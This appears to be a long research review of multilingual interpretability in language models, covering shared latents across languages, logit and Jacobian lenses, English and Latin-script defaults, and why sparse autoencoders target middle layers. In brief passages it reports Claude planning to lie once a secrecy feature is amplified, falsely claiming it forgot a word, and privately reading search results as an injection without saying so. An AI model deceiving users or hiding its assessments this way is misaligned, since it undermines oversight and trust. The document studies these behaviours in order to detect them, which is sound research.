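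Some language-independent latents do not represent concepts. *LangFIR* (2026) gives two examples from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. One is active on 88% of tokens, almost regardless of content, and the other responds to formatted headings and punctuation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for latents that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer to a problem. The most consistent ones responded to the punctuation that separates the reasoning from the answer, to the word that introduces the answer ("is", "ist" or "es"), or to the tokens that begin a new step. Some latents for new steps were active as early as layer 3. Early layers can therefore contain many language-independent latents without representing many concepts.

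The frequent latents are still important. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the ones shared by all 15 languages, the model became worse at predicting text in every language. At the strongest setting they tested, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 10% in English and French and about 26% in Turkish and Bulgarian.

### The depth of each part of a computation

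Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit a model uses to find the opposite of "small". As the previous section described, they could replace the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") or the language without disturbing the other two. The model represents these three parts at different depths, and some of them at different tokens.

1. At the word "small" itself, a group of early features represents the idea of size.
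2. At the final token of the prompt, which is an opening quotation mark, features in the first few layers indicate the language.
3. At the same final token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an antonym. They change where the model's attention goes, which helps turn the idea of smallness into the idea of largeness.
4. Multilingual features that promote words for "large" then combine with the language features to produce "large", "grand" or "大".

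Most of the features in the multilingual groups were active in all three languages, as the account predicts. But the size features are language-independent and appear in early layers, so a model doesn't need to reach its middle layers to represent the meaning of a common word. A longer word can require more processing. In the French prompt, the model first assembles "contraire" (opposite) from several tokens, and the assembled word then activates the abstract features.

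The circuit also has language features from the first few layers onward, alongside the representation of the concept, and these take effect when the model chooses a word. English seems to be the default, in that the multilingual features promote English words more directly. Harrasse and colleagues similarly found that, in their own models, the late-layer latents that control the output language get their information from early layers and from the token embeddings. When they replaced one language's late latents with another's, words in the new language became much more likely, but producing the right word usually took further adjustments.

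Some predictions hardly use the shared middle stage. Harrasse and colleagues compared prompts that call for a content word with prompts that call for a function word. To complete "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", their models used groups of multilingual latents in the middle layers, whichever language the prompt was in. For "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), where the next word is "of" or "de", most of the circuit was specific to the language. This makes sense, because the choice of a preposition depends more on the grammar of one language than on a concept shared across languages. A model can also link a word to its translations before the middle layers, sometimes as early as layer 0 when the tokenizer leaves words whole.

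Evidence from circuits is detailed but selective. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present only successful cases. The method also doesn't explain how attention patterns form, although attention is essential to the antonym step. The measurements of overlap cover far more text, so they are better evidence of how common the pattern is.

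### Inserting concepts at different depths

Inserting a vector from one prompt into another can show at what depth a representation affects the output. Körner and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token of the word to be translated with their averaged concept vector, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. EuroLLM, which has 24 layers, produced the inserted concept when the replacement began at any tested layer from 6 to about 14. The method became unreliable when the replacement began later.

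Replacing the vector in later layers can fail even if the vector is still language-independent. To produce an answer, the model has to move the word's meaning to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next token. If attention has already done this by layer 14, replacing the vector at the original word is too late to change the answer, whatever that vector represents. The experiment shows that a usable language-independent representation exists before this point, but not where it ends.

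The results also provide evidence for separate stages that measurements of activity can't. Inserting a concept directly skips the step in which the model interprets the input word. If the stages are separate, the input language should then matter much less, while the output language should matter as much as before. Körner and colleagues largely found this pattern. The input language affected accuracy much less than in ordinary translation, although results for Swahili, which was not in the training data, fluctuated more than the others. Insertion improved accuracy most for English output, less for Chinese and least for Russian, roughly in line with each language's share of the training data.

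Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept it is about to translate. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Gemma 3 4B, in which the researchers replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with one from a donor prompt. In one part of the study, where the replacement could change only the content of the output and not its language, they compared donors that matched the prompt with donors assigned at random. The two kinds of donor began to have different effects at layer 17, halfway through the 34-layer model. Before that layer, the last token apparently held little information about the specific content of the answer.

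Both results agree with the antonym circuit, where, at the final token, language features appear in the first few layers and antonym features appear only in the middle layers. They also show that a statement about depth has to specify the token, because the meaning of "small" can be present at the word itself in an early layer and reach the end of the prompt only in a much later layer.

### When shared concepts appear during training

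Körner and colleagues tested whether a model first learns separate concepts for each language and merges them later. They compared 26 versions of EuroLLM saved at different points in its training. The first version had processed about 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens, or a little over 1%.

If language-specific concepts developed before shared ones, vectors from English-only prompts should work well before averages over other languages do. At first, the English vectors did work best for English output, but the averages were not far behind. For Russian and Chinese output, the averages worked as well or better from the start. For most language pairs, the averages also kept up with ordinary translation throughout training. This suggests that language-specific concepts don't exist for long before shared ones. The earliest versions of the model still translated poorly, and much of the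 output from the first two was gibberish.

Translation continued to improve, especially in the last tenth of training and for languages with less data, such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian. During that last tenth, the training data included texts with translations in several languages, whereas earlier data had mostly paired one language with English. Körner and colleagues think the new translations aligned the languages more closely. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

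The results for two other models are consistent with shared concepts developing early in training. In Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, inserting concepts already worked in the first available version, which had processed 210 billion tokens. OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on English text that probably contained other languages by accident, improved more gradually. The researchers inserted concepts at layer 10 in all their main experiments, so they could tell when shared concepts become usable, but not whether the layers with the most shared features move as training continues.

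### Why the studies place the peak at different depths

Most of the studies find that language-independent features peak between the early-to-middle layers and the exact centre of the network. The studies count different things and use different models.

| Study | Model | What it counts | Where sharing is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT features active anywhere in a paragraph | Middle |
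| Harrasse and colleagues | 12-layer models | CLT latents, weighted by how often they are active | Middle |
| Karne | Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) | Residual-stream latents at the end of a sentence | Lower-middle |
| Karne | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Residual-stream latents at the end of a sentence | Middle |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | Very frequent latents in feed-forward outputs | Early to middle |

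The result in the last row has the clearest explanation. Latents active in nearly every text will mostly respond to grammar and formatting, which a model can detect in its early layers.

The studies also differ in whether they examine the residual stream or the feed-forward blocks. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, so studies of it should find that shared concepts persist into later layers than studies of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) or feed-forward outputs do. But Karne found an earlier peak in Gemma 3 27B than the CLT studies found in their models, so this difference can't be the main reason the results disagree.

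The choice of token may matter more. At the end of a sentence, the model has to predict how the next one begins, in the right language. This could cause language-specific features to replace shared ones in earlier layers than they do mid-sentence. The change would barely show in a count of features over a whole paragraph. No one has tested this by comparing sentence-final and mid-sentence tokens in the same model with the same dictionary.

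Karne also found that shared features peaked at different depths in Gemma and Llama, using the same sentences and formula for both. The two sets of SAEs were different, so this doesn't prove that the models are organized differently. Still, "the middle layers" is a rough description, and the layer with the most shared features may be at a different relative depth in each model.

### Abstract features in later layers

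Abstract features are not necessarily most common in the same layers as language-independent ones. Andrylie and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label their language-specific latents. The labels mostly described word endings, function words and punctuation in early layers, phrases in middle layers, and sentence structure, conversational flow and style in late layers. Two English-specific latents in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B distinguish conversational or narrative English from formal, factual English. If the labels are accurate, these latents are quite abstract, because no particular word makes a text formal.

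*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examined informal language, which is abstract and occurs in many languages. It compared latents active on at least 5% of slang tokens at two layers of a model, and found 892 at layer 9 and 169 at layer 20. The latents shared between languages had more similar directions at layer 20. Slang also activated fewer latents than literal uses of words did at layer 20, whereas at layer 9 it activated more. The counts alone would suggest that informality is mainly an earlier-layer property, but having fewer latents doesn't mean that layer 20 represents it less well, and layer 20 is the better candidate for a compact representation shared between languages. With only two layers, the comparison can't show where either measure peaks.

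## Whether the shared middle layers work in English or depend on script

A text and its translation activate many of the same features in a model's middle layers. These features may be independent of language, but a model that converted everything into English before processing it would produce the same overlap. The features might also depend on the script, or exist alongside a large amount of language-specific information.

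The strongest version of the claim that languages share the middle layers is that these layers hold only concepts common to all languages ("only shared"). A weaker version is that most of the content is common, but some may be specific to particular languages ("mostly shared"). A third possibility is that models share concepts between languages but more readily turn them into words of one language, usually English ("shared with a default").

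### The logit lens and the case for English

Much of the evidence that models work in English comes from the logit lens, a technique for reading a middle layer as if it were the last one. Normally, only the vector h that leaves the last layer goes through the unembedding. The unembedding has an output vector uₜ for each token t. It gives the token a score, called a logit, equal to uₜ · h, and converts the scores into probabilities:

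P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h)

Residual-stream vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can put a vector from layer 40 into this formula and see which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training data was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur" (flower), so the next token should be "花". The chosen words were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so the researchers could track the probability of each version from layer to layer. In the 80-layer model, the lens showed nearly equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens until about layer 40. The English word then dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, although neither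 the question nor the answer was in English, and the Chinese word took over in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test from single words to whole sentences. They had four models write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the lens showed the English equivalent of each word. For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, the lens showed the equivalent for 41% of words in Aya 23, a model covering 23 languages, and 71% in Gemma 2, which they list as English-only. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for function words. As Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English counterpart of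 "du".

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors computed from English text worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that the source language should make no difference in a universal space, and conclude that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English.

### Why an English read-out need not mean English processing

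The lens can show English even if the vector contains nothing specific to English. In an invented example, the stream's three dimensions represent the idea of a flower, Chinese output and the context of the sentence. The output vector for "flower" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "花" is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Depth | Vector | Logit of "flower" | Logit of "花" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (5, 0, 10) | 5 | 3 |
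| Late layer | (5, 5, 10) | 5 | 7 |

In the middle layer, the vector represents the concept and the context but no language. The lens still makes "flower" about seven times as likely as "花" (e² ≈ 7.4), because the English output vector is closer to the concept. When a later layer adds the Chinese component, the ratio reverses. The model never translates from English. The context component is the largest of the three, but the lens can't detect it because it affects neither logit.

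Wendler and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, and found that real vectors contain a lot that the lens doesn't show. They measured how closely each vector aligned with the output vectors, on a scale where an average output vector scores 100%. In the 80-layer model, scores stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the prediction switched to Chinese. They concluded that the model works in concepts with a bias towards English, rather than in English itself.

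The way researchers build a lens can also affect which language it shows. Some researchers fit the lens on sample text so that it converts a middle-layer vector into a final-layer one. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same vectors. At one layer of Ministral 3 8B, the two lenses gave a different most likely token for every prompt, whereas refitting a lens on the same language changed that token for at most 10% of prompts.

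The two lenses' outputs often differed only in wording. When He and colleagues broke the output vectors down into features shared by several tokens, they found a layer where the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for up to 78% of prompts. These results don't directly overturn the earlier ones, because the plain logit lens involves no fitting, but they show that the language of a read-out depends on the lens as well as the vector.

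Another possible explanation for the steering results is that topic vectors, which are estimated from example sentences, are cleaner in the language the model handles best. Schut and colleagues found that the vectors for one topic were fairly similar across languages, and that blending a model's vectors for the same fact in two languages had little effect on accuracy. Both findings suggest that the languages share much of their content.

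### A shared stage without English

A more direct test is to remove English from the training data. The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English still had its most multilingual latents at layers 5 and 6 of 12, so it can't be using English as its common form. Because its training data was split equally among French, German, Arabic and Chinese, a shared stage doesn't depend on any other dominant language either.

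The experiment doesn't rule out that a model trained mostly on English relies on English. Among the models trained on some English, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data grew. So the training data seems to affect how close the shared representation is to English, even if the shared stage would develop anyway.

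Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" promote the English word most directly, while other languages rely more on additional features that promote a word in one particular language. This could explain why a lens would show English even though the features are shared. English is the model's default output, and the features for an English opening quotation mark act mostly by suppressing other features that would make "large" less likely in English and its equivalents more likely in other languages.

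If a model has a default language, it should need less of a signal to select that language than to select others. Consistent with this, Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages have fewer latents that are active on a large proportion of their tokens.

The middle layers may not always default to English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) uses the logit lens to compare several reasoning models. In CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, the lens showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onwards, while Qwen 3 shifted towards English earlier and also had many Chinese tokens. The researchers treat this as suggestive rather than causal evidence, and it has the same weaknesses as the lens evidence for English.

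### One language in two scripts

A model could share concepts between languages and still process the same language differently when it is written in different alphabets. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about whether this happens.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the latents active in five Gemma 3 models on 30 Serbian sentences, each written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The overlap between the two versions of a sentence rose with model size, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell.

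| Model size | Same sentence in both scripts | Unrelated sentences in different scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 0.50 (10.0) | 0.42 (8.9) |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.65 (11.8) | 0.21 (5.2) |

In the smallest model, a sentence shares only about one more latent with its version in the other script than with an unrelated sentence. In the largest, it shares between six and seven more. Memorized pairs of texts probably don't explain the overlap. When Karne compared a sentence in one script with a paraphrase in the other, a combination that rarely occurs in training data, the average overlap was still 0.47, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

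*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* reports almost the reverse. The study used software to convert Hindi and other languages into Latin letters, then compared the neurons and latents associated with each version. The overlap was mostly below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, while latent overlap stayed low at every layer. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These models could translate much of the converted text, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the separation.

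Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Karne counted every active latent. The other study counted only neurons and latents that favour particular languages, so it would exclude a latent for winter that is active in every language. Suppose a Hindi sentence in its usual script activates 15 latents, of which 12 represent its content in any language and 3 are specific to Hindi in that script. The romanized version activates the same 12, plus 3 different ones. Counting every latent gives an overlap of 12/18, or 0.67, while counting only the language-specific latents gives 0. Both results could therefore be correct for the same model.

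The studies also used different kinds of text. Serbian speakers use both alphabets every day, so training data contains the same words in both. Conversion software follows fixed rules, and its spellings may be much rarer in training data than the ones people use when they type Hindi in Latin letters. That would give a model less opportunity to link them to the usual spellings. Even removing the accent marks from the converted Hindi changed most of the language-associated units. Neither study applied the same counting method to natural and artificial spellings, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the texts and how much from the counting.

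In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts and in the romanized forms that people actually use. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the two scripts in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in the later ones. They also traced the choice of script to a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In prompts written in romanized Hindi, they replaced the activations of five heads between layers 20 and 30 of 32 with those from native-script prompts. When they kept the replacement in place throughout the answer, the model always switched to the native script. Replacing the activations of five random heads had no such effect.

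No comparable set of heads controlled the switch to Latin script, because many heads each contributed a little. Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign that Latin script is the default and that other scripts need a dedicated mechanism. When they asked the models to rewrite Malayalam words in scripts such as Greek or Devanagari, the logit lens sometimes showed Latin spellings before the requested script in the last ten layers. As with English words, this may just mean that Latin output vectors are closer to the shared representation. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence that Latin script is the default because it changed what the model wrote.

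### Language identity at every depth

Martins and Dunn (2026) conclude in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that these features are present throughout the layers. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B and trained a classifier to identify the language from the averages. With about 200 languages, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

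Martins and Dunn also took 400,000 sentences with versions in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and calculated an average vector for each language. At the first, eighth and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the other two. They infer that language organizes the representations more than content does.

The inference is too strong, because language can be easy to recover even if it makes up a tiny part of the vector. Suppose each sentence vector is the sum of a content part and a language part at right angles to it. Averaging over many sentences cancels most of the content, so a language's average vector mainly reflects its language part. If a sentence's content adds 100 to its squared distance from every average, and a mismatch in language adds 1, the squared distance is 100 from its own language's average and 101 from the others.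 The sentence is therefore always closest to its own language's average, although language accounts for only about 1% of the squared distance to the others. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that their results don't rule out language-independent concepts.

They also report that the model leans towards Spanish when a sentence is valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, but their counts for 70 such sentences are less clear. At layer 8, 77% of the sentences were closest to the Portuguese average, and at layer 16, 68% were closest to the French average.

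Late layers take input only from the residual stream, so any information they use about the text's language has to pass through the middle layers at some token. The high classification scores are good evidence that it does, at least in this one small model.

### When a model commits to an output language

The replacement experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* show when this information begins to affect the output. The researchers chose two translations of the same sentence, one that a model did well and one that it did badly, such as Chinese to English and Chinese to Norwegian Nynorsk. They then copied the last-token vector from the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one.

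In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, vectors from prompts that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16, they made the model write in English in most cases. A vector from a prompt about an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so at this depth the vectors transferred a signal for English rather than the sentence's content.

Content began to transfer one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the vector from a matching prompt gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying vectors from unrelated prompts never gave much more than the 25% expected by chance. When the successful prompt asked for a language such as Russian or Swedish, the output language mostly didn't begin to change until layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two other models.

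| Model | Number of layers | English signal | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

A logit-lens check on Gemma was consistent with the results of the interventions. When the model translated into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens was only 5% to 10% up to layer 23 but reached 97% by the end. Well-resourced languages in Latin script behaved like English in the replacement experiments, so the early English signal may reflect a broader default, which would fit the default to Latin script that Gurgurov and colleagues found.

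The prompt names the language, so if researchers replace one vector at layer 16, later attention blocks can still retrieve the original language from the other tokens. The late change therefore doesn't mean that the model determines the output language only at that point. Even the late replacements switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in at most 44% of cases, and from Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%.

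SAEs also captured the English signal poorly. The 50 most relevant latents accounted for about 80% of the average difference between successful and unsuccessful prompts at layer 13 of Gemma, but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the signal took effect. When hand-picked language latents were added or removed, between 0% and 5% of outputs were in English, the same as with no intervention. Copying or adding whole vectors raised this to between 76% and 97%. A study that relies on SAE latents could therefore make the middle layers look more language-neutral than they are.

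### Which version of the claim survives

In the models that researchers have tested this way, the middle layers contain language-specific information as well as shared content. Language is recoverable at every depth of one model, and an English signal in the middle layers of three others affects their output. Whether the content is mostly shared is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what one counts. In a large model, the same Serbian sentence written in two scripts has most of its latents in common, but counting only language-associated units gives a low overlap for romanized Hindi. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how much of a vector represents language.

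The "shared with a default" view fits the evidence best. It explains why the logit lens shows English in models that have multilingual features, and it is compatible with a shared stage in a model trained without any English. It also predicts that a model trained mostly on Arabic would have an Arabic default. This prediction still needs a causal test, because Harrasse and colleagues varied only the share of English and the evidence from Japanese comes only from the logit lens.

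## Why sparse autoencoders are often trained on a middle layer

Many of the best-known abstract features, such as those for sarcasm and errors in code, come from SAEs trained at a single depth of a single model. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the feed-forward layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run, and because using it should reduce a problem they call cross-layer superposition. They chose the middle layer because they thought it was likely to contain "interesting, abstract features".

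An SAE trained on the residual stream can need far fewer weights than one trained on the wider hidden layer of a feed-forward block, because an SAE needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight per input dimension for each latent. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, an SAE with about 1 million latents would need 8.6 billion weights. An SAE with the same number of latents trained on a feed-forward layer four times as wide would need 34 billion.

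Cross-layer superposition occurs when a network builds one feature out of contributions from several layers. This can happen because training rewards the right output, which often doesn't depend on which of two neighbouring layers does a given computation. Suppose four layers each add 1 unit along the direction for sarcasm, and a sparse autoencoder's latent for sarcasm has a bias of −1.5. In a sparse autoencoder trained on any one layer's output, the latent would stay off because 1 − 1.5 is negative. In the residual stream after all four layers, the contributions add up to 4, so the latent has an activation of 2.5.

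Neither of these reasons favours a middle layer. An SAE on the residual stream takes the same amount of compute at every layer, and cross-layer superposition is, if anything, a reason to choose a later one. In the example, an SAE placed after the second of the four layers would give sarcasm an activation of only 0.5. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features partly represented by later layers still cannot be interpreted properly.

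The team chose a middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They relied on earlier work for this and did not compare layers. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues had suggested that early layers turn tokens into fairly concrete concepts, middle layers deal with more abstract ones such as "any clause that describes music", and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. They studied neurons, not SAE latents. The team also cited a note on an eight-layer model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting, and a video on the neurons of a 40-layer model, subtitled "rough early thoughts".

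Training a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer is the right choice only if abstract features are the ones worth finding, they are concentrated in the middle layers, and a single layer is enough to capture them.

### Whether abstract features are the ones worth finding

Middle-layer latents for abstract concepts are probably useful for checking a model for dangerous tendencies. A model can deceive without using any particular words, so a latent for the word "lie" would miss most deception. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for secrecy, and when they set it to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned to lie to the user while reasoning on a scratchpad. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised its activation, the model revealed the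 word and explained that it could not forget. They might not have thought to look for this latent, which is a reason to collect many abstract latents at once.

To explain how a model writes, researchers also need concrete features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to only one word. In 178 of 208 combinations of dictionary and layer, deleting such a latent lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than deleting a comparison latent did. These latents are also easier to verify than abstract ones, because it is clear whether a passage contains a particular word. Whether abstract features are the most valuable therefore depends on the purpose of the research.

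### The selection effect

Finding abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer is not evidence that the middle has more of them than other layers. Suppose that 5% of the features halfway through the model are abstract. Sparse autoencoders trained there would look the same even if 5% of the features were also abstract one-fifth and four-fifths of the way through.

When many researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only on a middle layer, published findings over-represent that part of the model. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, describes SAEs trained only on layer 6 of the 12 in GPT-2 small. Even if a model's early, middle and late layers were equally rich in abstract features, most reported features could come from the middle. If each study found 100 features in every layer it examined, nine studies of only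 the middle layer and one of all three would report 1,000 findings from the middle and 100 from each of the other two. Anyone who then chose the middle because of these reports would add to the imbalance.

Researchers have to apply the same test at many depths to find where abstract features lie. The translation comparisons described earlier do this, but they measure language independence. Two studies from 2026 offer evidence that doesn't depend on translation.

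### Latents for single words at different depths

If abstract features are concentrated in the middle layers, latents for single words should be more common in other layers. Cho and colleagues looked for such latents among 3.9 million from six models. In GPT-2 small, they examined the 20 tokens that activated each latent most. They counted a latent if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest, forms of one token made up at least 60% of the 20, and that token was a complete word. Only 364 latents met all three conditions, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0.

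This result separates the first layer from all the others, not the middle from the end, so it is weaker support for the expected pattern than it seems. Layers 2 to 11 each contain between 0 and 4 of these latents, so they are as rare near the output as in the middle. The researchers think the latents are concentrated in layer 0 because it encodes each token before attention brings in information from other positions. If so, layer 0 could hardly contain context-dependent features. The count also leaves out most latents that respond to one token, because it requires a complete word. Without that requirement, it rises from 364 to 4,227.

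The results differ for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The table shows the share of latents that qualified at four depths. BatchTopK is another method of training SAEs.

| Layer | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35% | 0.50% | 0.79% |
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.95% | 0.20% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.80% | 0.98% |
| 11 | 0.00% | 0.67% | 0.69% |

The Gemma figures come from a different test, which makes the flat profile hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues compared each latent's direction with the model's token embeddings and selected latents that matched one token much better than any other. They set the cut-off at the 99th percentile within each layer, so at most about 1% of a layer's latents could qualify. A layer with many word-specific latents could therefore score about the same as a layer with few. The two sets of SAEs also give different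 results for layer 1 of the same model, so the count depends partly on how researchers trained the SAEs.

Context-dependent features may appear as early as the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. The method approximates the combined output of several first-layer attention heads as a linear summary of that text, then uses the model's weights to find which neurons respond to which summaries. Some of the neurons it found were inactive on the one text used for calibration. Such a neuron could detect a topic by adding up weak evidence from many words, without needing any particular word. One round of attention is apparently enough for this simple form of abstraction.

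### A workspace in the intermediate layers

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model could put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many mental processes at once. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

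The researchers read the representations with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that likewise yields a ranked list of words. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change to the vector would, on average, change the final layer:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying a vector h by the matrix J translates it into the final layer's terms, and the unembedding then gives each word a score. Suppose a layer represents "flower" as (0, 5), the output vector for "flower" is (1, 0), and later layers usually move the second coordinate into the first. The logit lens gives "flower" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first converts the vector to (5, 0), so it gives "flower" a score of 5.

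The lens can list words that do not appear in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's reply mentioned no suspicion.

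This kind of readable content appeared from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The lists of words were mostly noise in earlier layers and matched the next token in later ones. Within this range, the same words tended to stay at the top of the list from one token to the next, as expected if they described the wider context.

The lens could miss such content in early layers that do contain it, as the workspace researchers acknowledge, so they ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They fed the model blends of the embeddings of two country names, in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This suggests that something in the model really does change at that depth,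 though it is evidence only for where the band begins.

The band of layers supports choosing a layer halfway through the model, but it doesn't show that the middle is special, because it extends well beyond the central third and its midpoint is 65% of the way through. Concepts that can be put into words also aren't necessarily abstract. "Spider", for example, is quite concrete. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss some of the most abstract ones.

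Even inside the band, the workspace is a small part of a layer. About 25 of the lens's word vectors are meaningfully active at a typical position, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Few SAE latents point in these directions, and most of the others represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

SAEs may miss small but important components, because reconstruction error depends on variance and not on importance. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so in principle they could miss a component that accounts for 10%. Such a component can have much more influence than its share of the variance suggests. In one experiment, only 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept lay in the workspace, but swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely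 answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength did so in only 5%. However, the SAE latents most closely aligned with the workspace may represent it better than the lens does, since they aren't restricted to single tokens.

The workspace also isn't involved in everything a model does. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Studying only the features for nameable concepts would not show how the model keeps writing in the right language.

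### Whether one layer is enough

A model can represent different steps of a problem at different depths. The workspace researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and used the lens to track the intermediate results. The number 21 did not reach the top of the lens's list of words until about 71% of the way through the model. The number 42 reached the top at about 79%, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

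A dictionary trained on one layer also reveals more about other layers when its features persist across them. Cho and colleagues matched latents in neighbouring layers by the similarity of their directions. In GPT-2 small, only 13% of the latents in layer 0 had a close match in layer 1, compared with 60% to 70% between most later layers. In the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, more than 95% had a match in the next layer.

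Losses compound over many layers. If 65% of latents persist from one layer to the next and the losses are independent, only about 8% remain after six layers. If 95% persist, 54% remain after 12. One layer could therefore represent much of the middle of Gemma but little of GPT-2. These figures may be too high, because two latents count as a match even if their cosine similarity is only 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

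Other evidence suggests that neighbouring middle layers have overlapping functions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones while models were running. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while deleting middle layers did little. The deleted layers may still contribute to the intact model's predictions, because later layers may compensate when they are missing.

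The main obstacle to covering every layer in the same detail is the computing power required. A model with 100 layers would need about 3.4 billion latents if each layer had a dictionary as large as the biggest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in all layers would take much more computing power than training the model.

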